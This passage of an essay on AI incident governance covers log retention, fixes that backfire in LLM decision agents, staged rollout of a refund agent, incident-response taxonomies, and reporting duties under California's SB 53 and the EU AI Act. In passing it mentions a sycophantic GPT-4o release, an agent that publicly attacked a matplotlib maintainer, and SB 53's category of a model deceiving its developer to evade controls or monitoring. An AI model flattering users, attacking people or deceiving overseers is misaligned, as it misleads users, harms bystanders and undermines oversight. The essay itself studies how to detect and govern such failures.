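Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the report and keeping the full one for investigators. But in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a failure goes unnoticed for six weeks, the evidence of how it began may be gone.

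The delay also determines how many people a failure affects. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and mishandles one in 500. If someone notices within an hour, the failure affects about one customer, but after ten days it has affected 200. Recording who noticed shows how well the monitoring works. If customers discover most of the failures, the shop's own alarms are missing them.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself. It also lists the balance between fixed categories and open description as an unsolved problem. A reasonable compromise is to let people describe incidents freely and have coders assign categories later, because a new kind of failure can be missed when people have to choose from a list of known ones.

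### Fixes that fail in other settings

A fix can work on the reported case and make other cases worse. *How LLM Decision Agents Break*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a method for checking this. It defines a failure as a violation of a stated rule under controlled conditions. Researchers build the smallest realistic setup that triggers the violation the same way every time, and inspect the model's reasoning to diagnose it. They then measure what each proposed fix makes worse in setups other than the one they tuned it on. The researchers applied the method to three kinds of regulated decision, and describe the fixes in their title as "non-portable".

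*Operational Alignment*, another ICML paper on the same framework, reports results from eight models and 209,072 decisions in matched pairs. Both versions of a case contain the same information relevant to the rule but differ in one realistic condition. Changing that condition could take a model from almost never breaking a rule to almost always breaking it. Standard fixes worked in some setups and backfired in others. In one setup, a reminder about a regulation raised violations of the rule it was meant to reinforce by 62 percentage points.

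Matched pairs are good evidence of what caused a change, which is hard to get from incident reports. But these were controlled tests, so they can't show how often fixes backfire in deployment. The 62-point rise is presumably an extreme case, but it is still a strong reason to rerun the tests for every known failure category after each fix. For example, if the shop tells its refund agent never to confirm a pending payment, it should check that the agent still confirms completed ones.

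### Trying a new version on real requests

Once a new version passes its tests, a team can expose it to real requests in stages. The safest first stage is replay, in which the new version receives requests that an earlier one has already handled. Replay affects no customers, and a team can repeat it after every change. But if the new version does something the old one didn't, such as asking a customer a different question, the log contains no response. OpenAI used a second model to imitate missing tool responses, but an imitation can be wrong. Past requests also can't include a format that a supplier introduces next month.

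In shadow running, the new version receives live requests alongside the current one, but nobody acts on its results. Mass General Brigham's "silent mode" worked much like this. Shadow running shows how the system copes with today's data and, if it receives all the traffic, with a full load, but not how people would react to the results. It's also a poor test of actions, because a shadow refund agent that isn't allowed to send money never has to deal with a pending payment. The team must make sure that the shadow version can't act, or customers might receive two refunds.

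A limited release gives the new version real work for a small share of users. It is the only one of these methods that shows what people do with the results, but rare failures take a long time to appear. If the shop sends the new version 2 percent of its 10,000 daily requests, or 200 a day, a failure that happens once in 2,000 requests would take about 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of occurring at least once, and somebody would still have to notice it. A small release can also miss failures that depend on load, like the mixed-up conversations that were almost invisible at a load of five and severe at a load of 100. And if the shop gives the new version only its simplest refunds, the results will look too good.

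*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals, but not whether it helps users verify its output. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o had this problem, because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

### An invented release decision

Suppose the new refund agent has handled 6,000 requests in a month, 2 percent of the total. The shop has listed the failures it worries about and set a limit for each.

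| Failure | Cases found | Chance of noticing a case | Rate could be as high as | Severity | Can the shop undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks for information it already has | 54 | 90% | 1.3% | Minor | Yes | 2% |
| Agent confirms a refund that nobody has paid | 19 | 95% | 0.49% | Moderate | Yes, by paying | 0.5% |
| Agent pays the wrong account | 3 | 50% | 0.26% | Serious | Yes, by paying again at its own expense | 0.05% |
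| Agent sends a customer's bank details to someone else | 0 | 20% | 0.25% | Severe | No | 0.001% |

The fourth column is the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate, adjusted for cases the shop would miss. For the bank details, the rule of three gives 3/6,000, or 0.05 percent. But the shop would notice only one leak in five, so the limit is five times as high:

3 / (6,000 × 0.2) = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

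The shop has found three payments to the wrong account and no leaks, but leaks could be almost as common and still be consistent with the data. The shop can estimate how likely it is to notice a failure by planting made-up cases in the records and counting how many its checks catch, although real cases may be harder to spot.

Before the release, the shop agreed on a rule for what to do next:

- **Widen** use to 10 percent of requests if every rate is within its limit, even at the highest plausible value, and the agent passes all the tests built from past incidents.
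- **Hold** at 2 percent if a rate may be over its limit but the shop can put the harm right.
- **Withdraw** the agent if it has caused severe harm that nobody can undo, or if the shop can't show that such harm is within its limit and has no safeguard outside the agent to prevent it.

Under this rule the shop withdraws the agent because of leaks, the one failure that nobody has seen. To show with its present checks that leaks occur in fewer than one in 100,000 requests, the shop would need 1.5 million requests without finding one, which would take more than 20 years at 200 a day. Removing the agent's access to bank details and letting the payment service look them up would be much quicker. The agent could then return to at most 2 percent of requests until the shop has dealt with payments to the wrong account, whose rate may be five times over the limit.

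The limits are judgements about what customers should have to put up with, and the shop can't derive them from statistics. Setting them in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result on the grounds that users like the product or a launch date is close. The shop should also hold the release if coders start choosing "none of these" more often, since the table covers only known failures.

### What organisations do after an incident

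Many public responses to AI failures have little to do with testing. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract and classify responses from one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three incident repositories. They classified 6,893 of the entries.

They started from MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy and added four categories for responses it didn't cover: corrective and restrictive actions; legal, regulatory and enforcement actions; financial, economic and market controls; and avoidance and denial. The full taxonomy has 32 subcategories. The added ones account for about 40 percent of all labels, and more than three-quarters of the classified entries include at least one.

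Separating denial from the other responses is useful because denial can prolong a failure. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as control failures that often involve missing or delayed feedback. A company that denies a problem withholds feedback from the regulators and courts that could act on it.

But the taxonomy records what the press reported, not whether an organisation kept its promises or whether its response worked. The press is also more likely to report a lawsuit than a new automatic test. The counts therefore can't show how often companies learn from their failures.

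### When the law requires a report

California requires reports only from developers of very large models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers four kinds of event:

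- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain dangerous uses or behaviour of a model.
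- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

All frontier developers must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state asks for the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. This is far less than Ezell and colleagues say investigators need. Members of the public can also submit reports, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary every year.

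In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the draft guidance, which covers death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The European Commission's notice about that guidance, *AI Act* (2025), gave August 2026 as the starting date.

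In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The regulation's explanation of the delay mentions three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 73, the reporting duty. However, those sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

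A separate duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a reporting template for providers of these models on 4 November 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states that the EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports from providers under its exclusive supervision, including those that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model.

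Neither set of rules is likely to require reports of a shop's false refund confirmation or an invented news digest. Official reports may eventually reveal severe incidents that companies would otherwise keep private, but researchers will still need other sources for everyday failures.

### Are users the test subjects?

When a company learns from failures in deployment, the people who suffer those failures help others avoid them, but few have agreed to this. Medical trials normally require participants' consent, whereas a customer whose refund request is handled by a new AI agent may not know that the agent exists.

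The alternative also causes harm, though, since employees mishandle refunds too. And some failures depend on conditions that nobody could have created before release, as with the EclipseLink plugin and Java 8. But a company still has no excuse for skipping easy checks, such as visiting the Thai clinics to see how dark they were.

A company should not release an agent if a plausible failure would be severe and irreversible and nothing outside the agent would stop it. Starting with 2 percent of customers doesn't solve this, because it exposes fewer people but leaves each of them at the same risk. The company also should not release an agent if it has no way of noticing the harm, since people would bear the risk and nobody would learn from it. Where shadow running could provide the needed evidence, as it partly did at Mass General Brigham, there is little justification for experimenting on patients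 first.

When the stakes are high but these conditions don't rule out release, people should know that the system is new and be able to choose another service. Users' consent doesn't cover people who never signed up, such as the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent publicly attacked, so a company also has to limit what its agent can do to them.

Companies also decide who does the work of correcting mistakes. The shop does most of this work if it checks its payment records every day and pays any missing refunds. If it waits for complaints, customers have to find the errors, and those who don't notice a missing refund never get their money.
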